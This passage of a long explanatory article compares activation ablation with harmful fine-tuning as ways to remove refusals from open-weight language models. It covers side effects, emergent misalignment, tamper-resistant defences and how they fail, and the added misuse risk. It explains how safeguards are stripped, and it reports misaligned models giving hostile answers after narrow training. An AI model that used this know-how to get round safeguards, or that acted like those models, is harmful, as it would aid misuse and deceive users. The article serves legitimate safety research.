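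Hosting sites could make the models harder to find, but have done little of this so far. Stokel-Walker reported in November 2026 that Hugging Face had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks while thousands of others without safeguards remained, and questioned how the site was applying its content policy. The code-sharing site GitHub, which hosts Weidmann's tool, told the Financial Times that it prohibits content that directly supports unlawful attacks but allows source code that people could use to develop malware, since such code has educational value. Weidmann told NPR that he is working to keep his tool available even if sites such as Hugging Face take ablated models down.

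## What else changes in a model after each method?

Both methods can change more than a model's refusals. Ablation usually leaves scores on standard tests almost unchanged, but later studies found that it made models less truthful and worse at difficult reasoning, and one found that it shifted their judgement. The side effects of fine-tuning are harder to predict because they depend on the training examples. Fine-tuning can also teach a model new skills, which ablation can't do.

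### Ablation and standard tests

Arditi and colleagues gave each of their 13 models six standard tests before and after ablation. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 academic subjects, scores changed by less than one point in 11 models. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 12 models stayed within two points of their original score. The table gives scores for six of the models before and after ablation.

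| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | 79.9 → 79.8 | 91.2 → 90.8 | 61.8 → 59.5 |
| Llama-2 70B | 63.0 → 63.1 | 53.0 → 54.5 | 52.8 → 51.8 |
| Gemma 7B | 51.7 → 51.8 | 32.0 → 31.3 | 47.1 → 44.7 |
| Yi 34B | 74.9 → 73.5 | 65.0 → 65.5 | 55.4 → 51.9 |
| Yi 6B | 63.2 → 62.6 | 40.6 → 39.0 | 50.1 → 44.2 |
| Qwen 7B | 56.8 → 54.8 | 48.1 → 41.8 | 51.6 → 47.9 |

The main exception was Qwen 7B, which lost 6.3 points on GSM8K, or about 13% of its original score. It also lost 2 points on MMLU. The researchers judged both losses too large to be due to chance. It's unclear why this model lost more than the others.

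TruthfulQA is a set of questions about popular misconceptions in subjects such as health, law and politics. All 13 models' scores fell, by 1.0 to 5.9 points. If a rise and a fall were equally likely, all 13 scores would fall only about once in 8,000 tries.

Many of these questions contain a false assumption, which a truthful model has to reject. One is why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships. The original Llama 3 8B model replied that there is no conclusive evidence of alien ships. The ablated version also said there is no definitive proof, but then suggested why a government might hide the truth. Rejecting a false assumption is a little like refusing a request, because both mean not going along with the user. The test also covers stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which safety training teaches models to treat with caution.

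The lower scores probably reflect a greater willingness to go along with the user, since scores on tests of ordinary knowledge hardly changed. The effect is only partial, since the ablated Llama model still corrected a user who asked for proof that the Earth is flat.

Fine-tuning has the same side effect. Yang and colleagues also saw TruthfulQA scores fall after harmful fine-tuning.

*Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) found the same pattern in a model ablated for legal work. Scores on MMLU and two other general tests changed by at most one point, while TruthfulQA fell by 7.1 points. The ablated model was arguably more faithful to the facts when summarising. The original sanitised 12.3% of its summaries, sometimes leaving out crucial details of the offence, while the ablated model sanitised only 3.7%.

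### Harder tests and newer models

Ablation lowered math scores in some later tests, although early results suggested that it changed little besides refusal. In *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, Young (2025) tested several implementations of ablation on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, and could compare scores before and after for three of them. Scores on MMLU and a test of common sense hardly changed, but the changes on GSM8K, a test of grade-school math, ranged from a gain of 1.5 points to a loss of 18.8.

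Both extremes came from the same model, Yi-1.5-9B. One implementation reduced its GSM8K score from 70.9% to 52.1%, another raised it to 72.4%, and a third left it at 70.5%. The loss is well outside the test's margin of error of about 2.5 points, while the gain is within it. The loss probably has more to do with how one implementation altered this model than with Young's suggestion that the parts of a model used for mathematics may overlap with those used for refusal. If that overlap were unavoidable, all three implementations should have harmed the model's mathematics. Young ran each combination only once, so it isn't clear how often such a loss would recur.

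Young also measured how much ablation changed the predictions of eight models on harmless requests. The two models that changed most still refused 42 and 54 out of 100 harmful requests, while the two that changed least refused 16 and 24. Larger side effects therefore don't always come with more thorough removal, and in some models ablation seems to do poorly at both removing refusals and limiting side effects.

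Ablation may do more damage to the abilities of models that reason at length before answering. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) tested four of them on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and a set of difficult reasoning puzzles. The ablated versions did worse in all but two of the comparisons, typically by 5% to 30% of the original score. Some of these figures are imprecise because the mathematics competition has only 30 problems, so a drop from 15 correct answers to 13 is a 13% loss. Still, random variation alone should have produced about as many gains as losses.

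One possible explanation is that small errors add up over a long chain of reasoning. Suppose a problem takes 50 steps and the model gets each one right 99% of the time. It solves the problem 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61% of the time. If ablation lowers its accuracy per step to 98%, this falls to 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36%. On a test with one step per question, the same change would lower the score by only one percentage point.

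### More thorough removal costs more

In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's open-weight models, for military use. The fine-tuned model answered only 3% of the questions that US Army veterans had written as examples of legitimate requests a model was likely to refuse. The researchers then ablated it more and more heavily and tested it at each stage.

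The table shows five of the ablated versions. Apart from the first column, the figures are changes relative to the original model's score.

| Veterans' questions answered | Military tests, average | General tests, average | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69.5% | −2.0% | −2.3% | −13.0% | +0.3% |
| 79.6% | −4.8% | −3.0% | −13.9% | +0.6% |
| 88.2% | −7.1% | −3.8% | −15.8% | +0.8% |
| 93.1% | −14.3% | −5.6% | −17.3% | +0.8% |
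| 82.7% | −34.2% | −10.3% | −21.8% | −1.7% |

Removing the last few refusals reduced the model's performance more than removing most of the others. Raising the share of questions answered from 3% to 69.5% lowered the model's average military score by 2%, and raising it further to 93.1% lowered the score by another 12 points. The heaviest edit did great damage and left the model answering fewer questions than several of the lighter ones.

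The losses were also uneven. School mathematics, the weak point in Young's study, barely changed here. In the version that answered 79.6% of the questions, scores fell by 16.2% on a test about the C-130 transport aircraft but stayed the same on one about combat medicine. Scores on a test of following instructions improved slightly at most levels of ablation. The researchers read cases that the original model had answered correctly and a heavily ablated version had not. They found no major pattern, and the ablated version's reasoning was as long as the original's but wrong more often.

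They also tested an ablated Gemma 3 model with 12 billion weights that somebody else had published. Its predictions were close to the original model's on the sample used to check the ablation, which is a common sign that an edit has done little other damage. But its scores on the general tests fell by 12.3% on average, including a 27.8% drop on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions.

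FitzGerald and colleagues work for EdgeRunner AI, which builds military models, and they argue that armed forces need models trained for military use from an early stage. They therefore have a commercial interest in showing that ablation is inadequate. Their figures also come from an automated method that varies the strength of the edit, and Arditi and colleagues' simpler edit might have larger or smaller side effects. But the results show that the size of ablation's side effects depends on how thoroughly someone wants to remove refusals, so a single figure for them can be misleading.

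### Changes in judgement

Ablation may also affect how a model judges questions that have no clear answer, which standard tests don't measure because they only check whether answers are right. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, examined this by having each model read the same analysts' notes and debate about a company on the Warsaw Stock Exchange, then bet on whether its shares would go up or down.

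The study covered 60 companies over 18 weeks, with five attempts at each decision. It compared a Gemma 4 model and a Qwen3 model with an ablated copy of each, so the four models made 21,600 decisions in total. The original models never refused the task, so any difference between an original and its copy had to be a side effect of ablation.

Both ablated models were more optimistic than the originals. Gemma bet on a rise 12.2 percentage points more often after ablation, and Qwen 7.4 points more often. Fafuła had predicted this effect in writing before collecting the data. The market rose during the period, but the original and ablated models saw the same evidence, and the gap also appeared in weeks when the market fell. The extra optimism didn't make the models better at picking shares.

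The models also reported their confidence in each decision as a number from 0 to 1. Ablation raised the Qwen model's average by 0.109 and lowered the Gemma model's by 0.008. Fafuła treats these opposite shifts as the most surprising result, because if ablation simply made the models speak more freely, both should have become more confident. The Gemma change is statistically detectable but tiny, so it may be safer to say that the Qwen model became clearly more confident and the Gemma model hardly changed.

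Each model also had to write a sentence criticizing its own decision. In these sentences, words expressing uncertainty fell from 3.7 to 2.7 per 100 words in the Gemma model and from 3.5 to 1.3 in the Qwen model. Fafuła settled on the word list after seeing the data, so this finding is more tentative than the one about optimism.

The study has one author and covers one task in one language, Polish. The same person made both ablated models and hasn't fully published the procedure. The study also didn't include a control with a random direction deleted from the same models, so the extra optimism might come from any edit to the weights rather than from removing refusal in particular.

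*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) did include such a control. It tested whether models could detect a concept's direction being added to their activations. Weakening the refusal direction made all five models better at telling these cases from ones where nothing had been added. The models' largest gains at any setting ranged from 14.6 percentage points in an OLMo model to 58.2 in a Gemma 3 model, though average gains were much smaller. Deleting a random direction instead mostly did not help.

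The refusal direction therefore affects some behaviour unrelated to harmful requests, possibly because models learn to deny having inner states in much the same way as they learn to refuse. This explanation is a guess, but it would fit Joad and colleagues' finding that one kind of refusal leads a model to stress that it isn't human.

These results qualify preliminary experiments by Arditi and colleagues, which suggested that ablation doesn't change a model's personality in conversation. A model can sound the same in a chat even when its overall tendency across thousands of decisions has changed.

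### Forgetting and imitation

One side effect of fine-tuning is forgetting, which may also be why fine-tuning on harmless data weakens refusal. The loss doesn't penalise a change that makes the training answers more likely but also makes the model worse at French or arithmetic. This damage can build up as training continues, whereas ablation makes a single calculated change.

Fine-tuning also makes the model imitate the training examples, including their style and mistakes. If another model wrote the examples, the fine-tuned model can pick up that model's habits too.

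Either effect could explain why Dombrowski and colleagues' fine-tuned Llama models typically lost 10 to 30 points on trivia answer quality. The fix depends on the cause. Better examples would reduce harmful imitation, while less training or adding ordinary examples would reduce forgetting.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour on subjects far from those in the training examples. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws without telling the user. The models then gave hostile or dangerous answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this kind of broad misbehaviour after narrow training "emergent misalignment".

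The effect also occurs with training data other than code. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports it in four models after fine-tuning on any of three narrow sets of examples, such as bad medical advice or risky financial advice. Some of these models had behaved unusually well beforehand because their developers had chosen the pretraining text for that purpose, but they still showed the effect.

It is less certain how broadly the misbehaviour spreads. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) found that the spread depends heavily on the format of the data, and that switching between requests for advice and coding tasks significantly reduced the rate of misaligned answers. A model trained on bad advice may therefore be much less misaligned when it writes code, so the change is narrower than the first results suggested.

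Harmful fine-tuning doesn't necessarily cause emergent misalignment. Its training examples show a model complying with a harmful request, whereas examples of flawed code or bad medical advice show a model harming a user who asked for something ordinary. Betley and colleagues found that models trained on flawed code behaved differently from models that simply accepted harmful requests. A model that has learned to mislead its own user would be unreliable for someone trying to misuse it.

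It's unclear whether anyone has tested ablated models for the same effect. Fafuła compares the shift towards optimism to emergent misalignment, but the study measured only decisions about shares. A direct test would put the same unrelated questions to a model before and after ablation and count the hostile answers. Ablation may produce fewer of them than fine-tuning on bad advice does, because it gives the model no examples of bad behaviour to generalise from.

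Deleting a direction can make misalignment worse. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* describes attempts to treat a misaligned model by ablating a misalignment direction, found in much the same way as the refusal direction. The model's misbehaviour decreased when the direction came from the model itself, but increased when it came from a model trained on flawed code. Because the model was already misaligned and the direction wasn't the one for refusal, this is weak evidence about ablating the refusal direction in an ordinary model.

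### Releasing capability and adding it

The most important difference between the methods is that ablation can only release abilities a model already has, while fine-tuning can add new ones. Suppose a model could give a useful answer to 60% of a set of dangerous questions but refuses nearly all of them. Ablation can bring the share of useful answers up to about 60%. Fine-tuning on poor examples might bring it to only 45%, because the model answers but answers worse. Fine-tuning on good examples in the same field might bring it to 75%. (These figures are invented.)

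*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) examined political censorship in four models, including refusals to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests. The researchers deleted a direction linked to that censorship instead of the usual refusal direction. Three of the models then gave accurate facts. The fourth, Qwen3-8B, stopped refusing but gave wrong answers. The researchers think the direction in this model is entangled with its knowledge of the facts, so deleting the direction damages that knowledge.

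After ablation, the military model became slightly better at following instructions, and the models in the introspection study became much better at detecting changes to their own activations. Ablation supplies no information about either task, so the refusal direction must have been suppressing abilities the models already had.

Fine-tuning does not have this limit, as Isaac and Gervais showed with their security training. The two methods can also be combined. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* that further training made already ablated models substantially better at chemistry.

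Adding expertise takes more examples than removing refusals does, and the examples have to be correct. A person who can't supply them is limited to what the model already knows, whichever method they use.

### Which side effects would hinder misuse?

A side effect protects people only if it stops someone from getting useful help, and the most obvious side effects are the easiest to avoid. A user who gets vague answers from a fine-tuned model or nonsense from an ablated one can download another version. Young's results for Yi-1.5-9B show how much the choice of version can matter.

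Losses in difficult reasoning would hinder someone misusing the model more, especially on a task with many steps, and they are harder to detect. The heavily ablated military model's reasoning was as long as before, but its answers were wrong more often, which a novice would be unlikely to notice. The usual checks may also miss the problem, as they seem to have done with the ablated Gemma 3 model that lost 27.8% on hard science questions.

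Changes in judgement are the least likely to be noticed. A model that accepts false assumptions, leans towards optimism and expresses less doubt might encourage someone to try a plan that won't work. That could waste a misuser's time, but it could also persuade a hesitant person to go ahead, and a failed attack can still hurt people.

These changes all affect people who mean no harm, too. Someone may use an ablated model only because the original refused too many reasonable questions, and then ask it about their health or savings. Such users face another hazard that Fafuła found when the downloaded copy of the ablated Gemma model came with an outdated formatting file that garbled its instructions. Fafuła discovered this only by checking the exact text that reached the model, which few ordinary users would do, and had to discard the first set of results.

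## Do protections against one method also stop the other?

A protection built against either fine-tuning or ablation usually stops the other method only partly, if at all. The main exception is leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model, because removing its refusals then exposes much less.

Gaps like this affect marginal risk because a person who wants to remove a model's refusals can choose the cheaper method:

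cost of removal = the lower of the cost of fine-tuning and the cost of ablation

As a hypothetical example, suppose ablation and fine-tuning each cost $5, and a developer finds a protection that raises the cost of fine-tuning to $50,000. Removing the safeguards still costs $5, because an attacker can use ablation. Ablation adds little risk to an unprotected model, which anyone could fine-tune instead, but it cancels the whole benefit of this protection. Likewise, fine-tuning would cancel the benefit of a protection that stops only ablation.

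### Training that resists fine-tuning

Tamper-resistant training tries to make a model keep refusing harmful requests after someone has fine-tuned it. The best-known method is TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance. In each round, the training software simulates a harmful fine-tuning attack and measures how harmful the resulting model is. It then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would do less damage. If θ stands for the model's weights and attack(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack, TAR tries to minimise:

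harmfulness of attack(θ) + λ × loss of ordinary ability in θ

The number λ sets how much importance the training gives to ordinary ability.

A related method, SEAM, trains the model so that adjustments that make harmful answers more likely also make it worse at ordinary tasks. Someone who fine-tunes the model to comply with harmful requests should therefore end up with a less capable one.

Independent tests of TAR have been discouraging. Hossain and colleagues tested a version of Llama 3 8B that TAR's developers had protected and published. They scored harmful answers from 0 to 1, and TAR lowered the worst score after tampering by 0.12. But even before tampering, the protected model scored about 18% on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, compared with about 45% for the unprotected model. Some of the loss came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers.

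The researchers themselves also applied seven protections, including TAR, to three models. None withstood the full range of attacks while preserving the model's abilities. TAR lowered the average harmfulness score from 0.85 to 0.79 in one model and had no effect in the other two. Some protections did better against a much weaker attack in which little of the training data was harmful. Booster, for example, reduced a Qwen model's score from 0.56 to 0.07. Such protections may therefore be more useful against accidental damage than against a determined attacker.

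According to a review by Casper and colleagues that Hossain and colleagues cite, developers of these protections often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning, while outside testers have found that the best protections last only several hundred. Qi and colleagues argue in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards* (2024) that such claims are easy to overstate because small changes to an attack can reverse the result. *Deep Ignorance* cites their critique as evidence that TAR struggled to resist fine-tuning, made models less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities.

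In May 2026, *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* reported that safeguards built against fine-tuning can remain vulnerable to methods that need no training. The paper also proposed adding simulated ablation to the safeguard training, which reduced those methods' success rates by 10% to 20%.

### Training that resists ablation

Some protections are designed specifically against ablation. One deletes the refusal direction during training and teaches the model to refuse without it. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) summarises published results showing that this training cut the success rate of ablation from 53% to 10% in the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3. A variant that deletes the direction at random during training cut the success rate by about 95%.

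Another approach spreads refusal over more features, so that deleting one direction leaves the rest. Researchers dispute whether refusal normally depends on a single direction. Labunets found that more varied refusal openings spread refusal over more features in a very small model. Extended-refusal training spreads the refusal signal across more of the reply. Models trained this way lost at most 10% of their refusals after ablation, compared with 70% to 80% for ordinary models.

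Researchers have also hidden the direction by training decoy directions into a model to mislead anyone who compares its activations on harmful and harmless requests. The decoys reduced the success rate of an automated ablation attack on Llama 3 8B from 88.7% to 18%.

These results come from separate studies with different attacks and tests, so they don't show which protection is best. Young warns that protections built around the refusal direction may lose their value if people start removing refusals without relying on that direction. Better resistance also doesn't prove that refusal has become more spread out. In one model with 7 billion weights, adversarial safety training moved refusal to an earlier layer, where it still occupied only a few dimensions.

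Training against ablation doesn't seem to protect a model from fine-tuning. Hossain and colleagues' main comparison included five protected versions of Llama 3 8B, one of them trained with ReFAT, which simulates ablation during training. Only TAR and one other method showed even partial improvement. All 21 models in the comparison, protected or not, had a harmfulness score above 0.74 after at least one attack. ReFAT may still work well against ablation, but that helps little if an attacker can fine-tune the model instead.

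### Safety data in pretraining

Safety pretraining puts safety material into the text from which a model first learns. Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025), in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, tested whether its effects survive ablation. They used several versions of SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion weights, whose pretraining had combined different ingredients:

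- text that a classifier had rated safe
- unsafe passages rewritten as educational or cautionary ones
- tags marking text as harmful or safe
- conversations in which an assistant refuses harmful requests

The researchers gave each version 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests before and after ablation. The version with all four ingredients held up best, still refusing most harmful requests after ablation. The version with only safe and rewritten text worked very well before ablation but lost many of its refusals afterward. Adding either tags or refusals made the model more resistant to ablation. How strongly a model refused before ablation was therefore a poor guide to how much of that refusal would remain.

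The paper concludes that training only on refusals is fragile, but it lists no version with refusals but none of the other ingredients. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that combinations of ingredients work better than safe and rewritten text alone.

The study also compared several widely used models. Ablation removed refusals from Llama 3.3 and, to a lesser extent, GLM-4, but not from Qwen3. Qwen3 isn't necessarily immune, though. According to the paper, the researchers subtracted each set's own average from its activations before looking for a direction. That removes the difference between the harmful and harmless averages, which Arditi and colleagues used to find the refusal direction. The edit still removed refusals from several models, but it may have missed the main direction in Qwen3 or in the versions of SmolLM2 that appeared resistant. A different ablation method might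 therefore rank the models differently.

The test also used only fifty harmful requests, so each one changes the result by two percentage points. The researchers didn't test fine-tuning, so it isn't known whether the most resistant version would also have withstood it.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Data filtering doesn't depend on refusal. If the pretraining text contains little about biological weapons, the model can provide little information about them even after it stops refusing. *Deep Ignorance* tested this by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data.

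The filter first searched each document for terms associated with biological threats. Documents with at least two of these terms went to a small language model, which judged whether they contained the kind of knowledge the researchers wanted to exclude. In a stricter version, the researchers removed every document that the word search flagged, which was about 8% of the pretraining documents. The two-stage filter used less than 1% of the compute needed to train a model.

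The filtered models scored about the same as random guessing when they judged each possible answer to a biology question separately, and their other abilities showed no loss. They still resisted relearning the missing knowledge when the researchers fine-tuned them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. Restoring knowledge is a much larger task than removing refusals. The 51 harmful examples that Dombrowski and colleagues used would total only about 15,000 tokens if each were 300 tokens long.

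Filtering should also limit what ablation can achieve, because ablation adds no knowledge, but the study didn't test this. Its tampering tests didn't include deleting a refusal direction, and its models lacked the chat training that usually teaches models to refuse.

Harmless fine-tuning didn't bring the missing knowledge back either. But it quickly weakened circuit breaking, a protection applied after pretraining that disrupts a model's activations when the model processes harmful text.

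Filtering has important limits:

- **Outside information.** When the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models could use it. Circuit breaking made this harder, but no protection withstood a combination of attacks. The researchers note that a person who can find the passage could also read it without the model, so the model may add little.
- **Longer attacks.** The fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors, or roughly $100 at $3 per processor per hour. A well-funded team could train for much longer, and the study doesn't show how long the protection would last.
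- **Scale.** The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model reached about 50% on a biology test. A larger model might work out some of the missing facts from related ones.
- **Timing.** A developer has to filter the data before pretraining, so it can't protect an existing model this way without training a new one.
- **Subject.** The study covers biology. Filtering is less suited to harms that need little special knowledge, such as abusive messages, and a model can't easily lose the ability to attack software while keeping the ability to repair it.

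Despite these limits, filtering is the best-supported of these protections against fine-tuning, and there is a clear reason to expect it to help against ablation too.

### Are newer models harder to ablate?

The developer of one ablation method claims that ordinary ablation increasingly fails on the latest models. Young tested this in November 2026 by comparing older and newer models from four families. The models had 22 to 32 billion weights, and the newer ones came out 9 to 23 months after the older ones.

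Young applied three versions of direction-based ablation to each model, with the same search budget and the same limit on how much the edit could change the model's responses to harmless requests. A classifier then judged the models' replies to 972 harmful requests. The figures after ablation are averages over the three versions.

| Older and newer model | Requests refused before ablation | Requests refused after ablation | Change after ablation, newer minus older |
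|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3.8-27B | 77% and 90% | 31% and 42% | +10.7 points |
| Gemma 2 27B and Gemma 4 31B | 88% and 89% | 61% and 66% | +4.7 points |
| OLMo 2 32B and Olmo 3.1 32B | 83% and 84% | 21% and 58% | +36.9 points |
| Mistral Small 2409 and 3.2 | 56% and 74% | 14% and 13% | −1.2 points |

Only the OLMo increase is clearly larger than the uncertainty, with a 95% interval of 22.1 to 51.7 points. The intervals are wide partly because the software's search for a good edit is somewhat random, and Young ran each search on these models only once. Repeating the searches on two smaller Qwen models typically changed the refusal rate by about 9 points, and in one case by 25. The average change across the four main families was +12.8 points, with an interval from −13.9 to +39.5. This interval is consistent with newer models being anywhere from somewhat easier to much harder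 to ablate.

The comparison also depends on how often each model refused before ablation. The newer Qwen model's refusal rate was 13 points higher than its predecessor's before ablation, so the 10.7-point difference afterwards isn't evidence of greater resistance. In the Mistral pair, the newer model started 18 points higher and ended at about the same level, so ablation removed more of its refusals. The Gemma increase came entirely from requests for malicious code. On the other requests, the newer Gemma model's refusal rate after ablation was 6.8 points lower than the older one's.

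The newer OLMo model resisted these edits much better than its predecessor, but it didn't resist every way of removing refusals. A method that doesn't rely on a refusal direction left it with slightly fewer refusals than the older model, and a publicly available altered version of it refused only 0.7% of the requests. Young suggests that more varied refusal openings could explain the resistance, as in Labunets's study, but didn't measure this.

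The study also doesn't show a general trend, because it covers only one step from an older to a newer model in each of four families, and the models differ in design and size as well as age. It didn't test fine-tuning, so even the OLMo result doesn't show that the newer model's safeguards are harder to remove overall.

### Strengthening and restoring the refusal direction

Developers can also use the discovery behind ablation to make a model refuse more. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, introduced ROSI, a permanent edit that strengthens the refusal direction without further training. It changes each weight matrix that adds to the residual stream:

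W′ = W + αrw̄ᵀ

Here r is the refusal direction, w̄ is the average of the rows of W, and α sets the strength of the edit. In the earlier toy example, W had rows (1, 2) and (3, 1), the input was (1, 2), and r was (0.6, 0.8). The average row is (2, 1.5), and its dot product with the input is 5. If α is 0.1, the edit adds 0.1 × 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.3, 0.4), changing the output from (5, 5) to (5.3, 5.4). The output's component along the refusal direction rises from 7 to 7.5.

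ROSI increased refusals of harmful requests in all nine models with ordinary safety training. Yi 6B's refusal rate rose most, from 81.3% to 99.5%. The edit also made jailbreaks less effective. The success rate of one collection against the 7-billion-weight Qwen 2.5 model fell from 90.7% to 36.7%. The main drawback was that small models refused more harmless requests. The smallest Qwen model answered 91.4% of these, down from 98.6%.

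TruthfulQA scores rose by 0.7 to 2.9 points in all nine models, whereas ablation had lowered them in all 13 models that Arditi and colleagues tested. This supports the idea that the refusal direction also affects how readily a model accepts a false assumption.

Abu Shairah and colleagues report that ROSI can also restore refusals in models deliberately fine-tuned to ignore safety. This fits Zhao and colleagues' earlier finding that harmful fine-tuning leaves much of the refusal signal in place.

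Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) address accidental damage in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*. They worked with versions of Llama 2 and Gemma 2 that others had fine-tuned for medicine, law or finance. Their method, SPECTRA, takes the refusal direction from the original chat model and adds it to the fine-tuned one. It changes only the parts of the weights that are most active on harmful requests, so that harmless requests are less affected.

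The largest improvement was in a Gemma model for finance. Before the repair, it answered 21% of a set of general harmful requests and 72% of harmful requests about finance. Afterwards, it answered none of the general requests and 7% of the financial ones. The repair did much less for the Llama model for finance, which went from answering 8.5% of the harmful financial requests to 7.1%. Refusals of harmless requests rose by an average of 0.2 percentage points across five models, compared with 7.5 points for ROSI in the same test.

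Neither protection does much against someone who holds the weights and wants the model to comply. Ablation removes the whole component along the refusal direction, however strong it is. In the toy example, projection turns both the original output, (5, 5), and the strengthened one, (5.3, 5.4), into (0.8, −0.6). The person could also fine-tune the model or keep using a copy from before the repair. Chhabra and colleagues acknowledge that attacks adapted to SPECTRA could probably get around it.

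These methods are more useful when whoever controls the model wants it to refuse. A hospital could repair a medical model that lost some of its refusals during fine-tuning. A company could strengthen a model's refusals before offering it through an API, where customers can only send requests and so can't reverse the edit.

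## How much misuse risk does activation ablation add?

Activation ablation probably adds a little to the misuse risk that harmful fine-tuning already created. It lets less skilled people remove refusals and makes altered copies of new models appear sooner. But most people who use an ablated model could probably have got similar help another way. Nobody has measured the added risk directly, so any estimate depends on a guess about what these people would have done without the method.

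### What the discoverers said

Arditi and colleagues announced ablation in an online post in April 2024 and published the full paper in June. In the post, they wrote that they didn't believe the method introduced any new risks, because people already knew how to remove refusals cheaply by fine-tuning, and because every chat model they tested had a publicly available base version with no safety training.

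According to the paper, activation ablation "marginally lowers the bar" for removing safeguards, since it needs neither training nor examples of harmful answers, but it doesn't substantially change the risk of releasing a model's weights.

These two positions are compatible if everyone who wants to misuse a model could already remove its refusals, because a method could then make removal easier without increasing misuse. The paper's concession matters only if the difficulty of fine-tuning had been stopping some of these people.

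The argument about base models is weaker because it depends on the one about fine-tuning. A base model follows instructions poorly, so someone who wants a compliant assistant would have to fine-tune it first.

The argument that ablation adds little misuse risk has four premises: fine-tuning was already public, cheap and effective; the people who can use ablation could have used fine-tuning instead; fine-tuned models are about as capable as ablated ones; and protections that fail against ablation also fail against fine-tuning.

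### Was fine-tuning already cheap and public?

This premise is well supported. By November 2023, four studies had shown that a small amount of fine-tuning removes refusals, and Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish had removed them from the best open-weight model of the time for under $200.

Ablation didn't make anything possible that hadn't been before, but it was more convenient than fine-tuning almost from the start because Arditi and colleagues released their code and a short demonstration that people could run. Lermen's team released neither the altered model nor the training data, so anyone who wanted to repeat the work had to prepare both.

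### Could the same people have used it?

Several researchers who commented on the April 2024 post doubted that ablation would matter in practice. One doubted that anyone who compared the methods with an open mind and tuned the fine-tuning properly would choose ablation. Another accepted that a cheaper way of removing safeguards would be a real result, but wanted proper benchmarks before anyone claimed that ablation was cheaper, and didn't think it could do anything that fine-tuning couldn't.

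Others disagreed. One replied that fine-tuning can be a hassle and that ablation is quick. Another pointed to the enthusiastic reception of an ablated Llama 3 model, arguing that people would have been bored by it if they already had something better.

By May 2026, ablated models on Hugging Face outnumbered those altered by other methods, according to NPR, so the sceptics were wrong about which method people would choose. One of the paper's supervisors later wrote that he had thought publication was clearly fine because anyone who cared would just fine-tune a model, but that he had been wrong, as there was real demand for ablation. He guessed that people preferred it because it was easier and cheaper, and because others had written good software and tutorials for it.

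A person who tunes the training carefully might still get a better model from fine-tuning, but most people who make these models don't want to do that work. The counts don't separate the two methods cleanly, because some makers may train a model briefly after ablating it to repair the side effects.

Researchers and skilled hobbyists could have used fine-tuning instead of ablation, but it is doubtful that other people could have. In a case described by NPR, a user of a cybercrime forum asked how to get around a model's safeguards to make scam calls, and another user recommended an automated ablation tool. The person asking evidently didn't know how to fine-tune a model, but ablation still wasn't essential, because the other user could have recommended a model that someone had already fine-tuned.

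The supervisor made a similar argument in defence of his original view, that once one person cares enough to remove an open-weight model's refusals, everyone else can use the result. He still believes that compliant open models would have been available either way.

### Are the altered models equally capable?

When ablated and fine-tuned models differ in capability, the ablated model is often better. Dombrowski and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a small, hastily assembled set of examples can make a model's answers noticeably worse, while ablation mostly preserved their quality. Ablation therefore gives a better model to someone who would otherwise have used a badly fine-tuned one.

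Careful fine-tuning closes this gap. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss with rewards for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its score on a test of hard science questions. But they used OpenAI's own training system and assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of over a million dollars.

A team like that can also teach a model new skills, which ablation can't do. It has little reason to prefer ablation, except perhaps as a quick first step. Ablation's advantage in quality is therefore greatest for the least skilled people, who are also the least able to carry out a complicated attack. That limits the added risk but doesn't remove it, because some harms, such as fraud and harassment, take little skill, and much of the concern about AI and biological weapons is about novices.

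### Do the same protections fail against both?

No current protection reliably keeps a model refusing after fine-tuning, so attackers can alter very few models with ablation that they couldn't alter with fine-tuning. Ablation therefore adds little risk, but this is partly because defences against fine-tuning are poor, and it doesn't mean the models are safe.

### How much of the uptake would have happened anyway?

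There are thousands of ablated models, but the number that would otherwise have kept their refusals may be smaller. Once a popular model has one good altered copy, the next hundred copies add very little misuse risk. It would be more useful to know how many original models have at least one good altered copy, and how soon after release the first one appeared.

The speed of ablation adds little misuse risk if people use the altered model for much longer than the time saved. Suppose that an ablated copy of a new model appears on the day of release, and that a fine-tuned copy would have taken a week (an invented figure). Ablation then gives people seven extra days with the altered model, which is about 2% of the total time if they use it for a year. The extra week would matter more if attackers could use the new model to exploit some weakness before defenders fixed it.

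Without ablation, some of the demand for models that don't refuse would surely have gone to fine-tuning. That demand existed before ablation did, and programmers could have automated harmful fine-tuning instead. But fine-tuning had a head start of several months, and ablated models still overtook fine-tuned ones. This suggests that convenience affected how many altered models people made, as well as how they made them.

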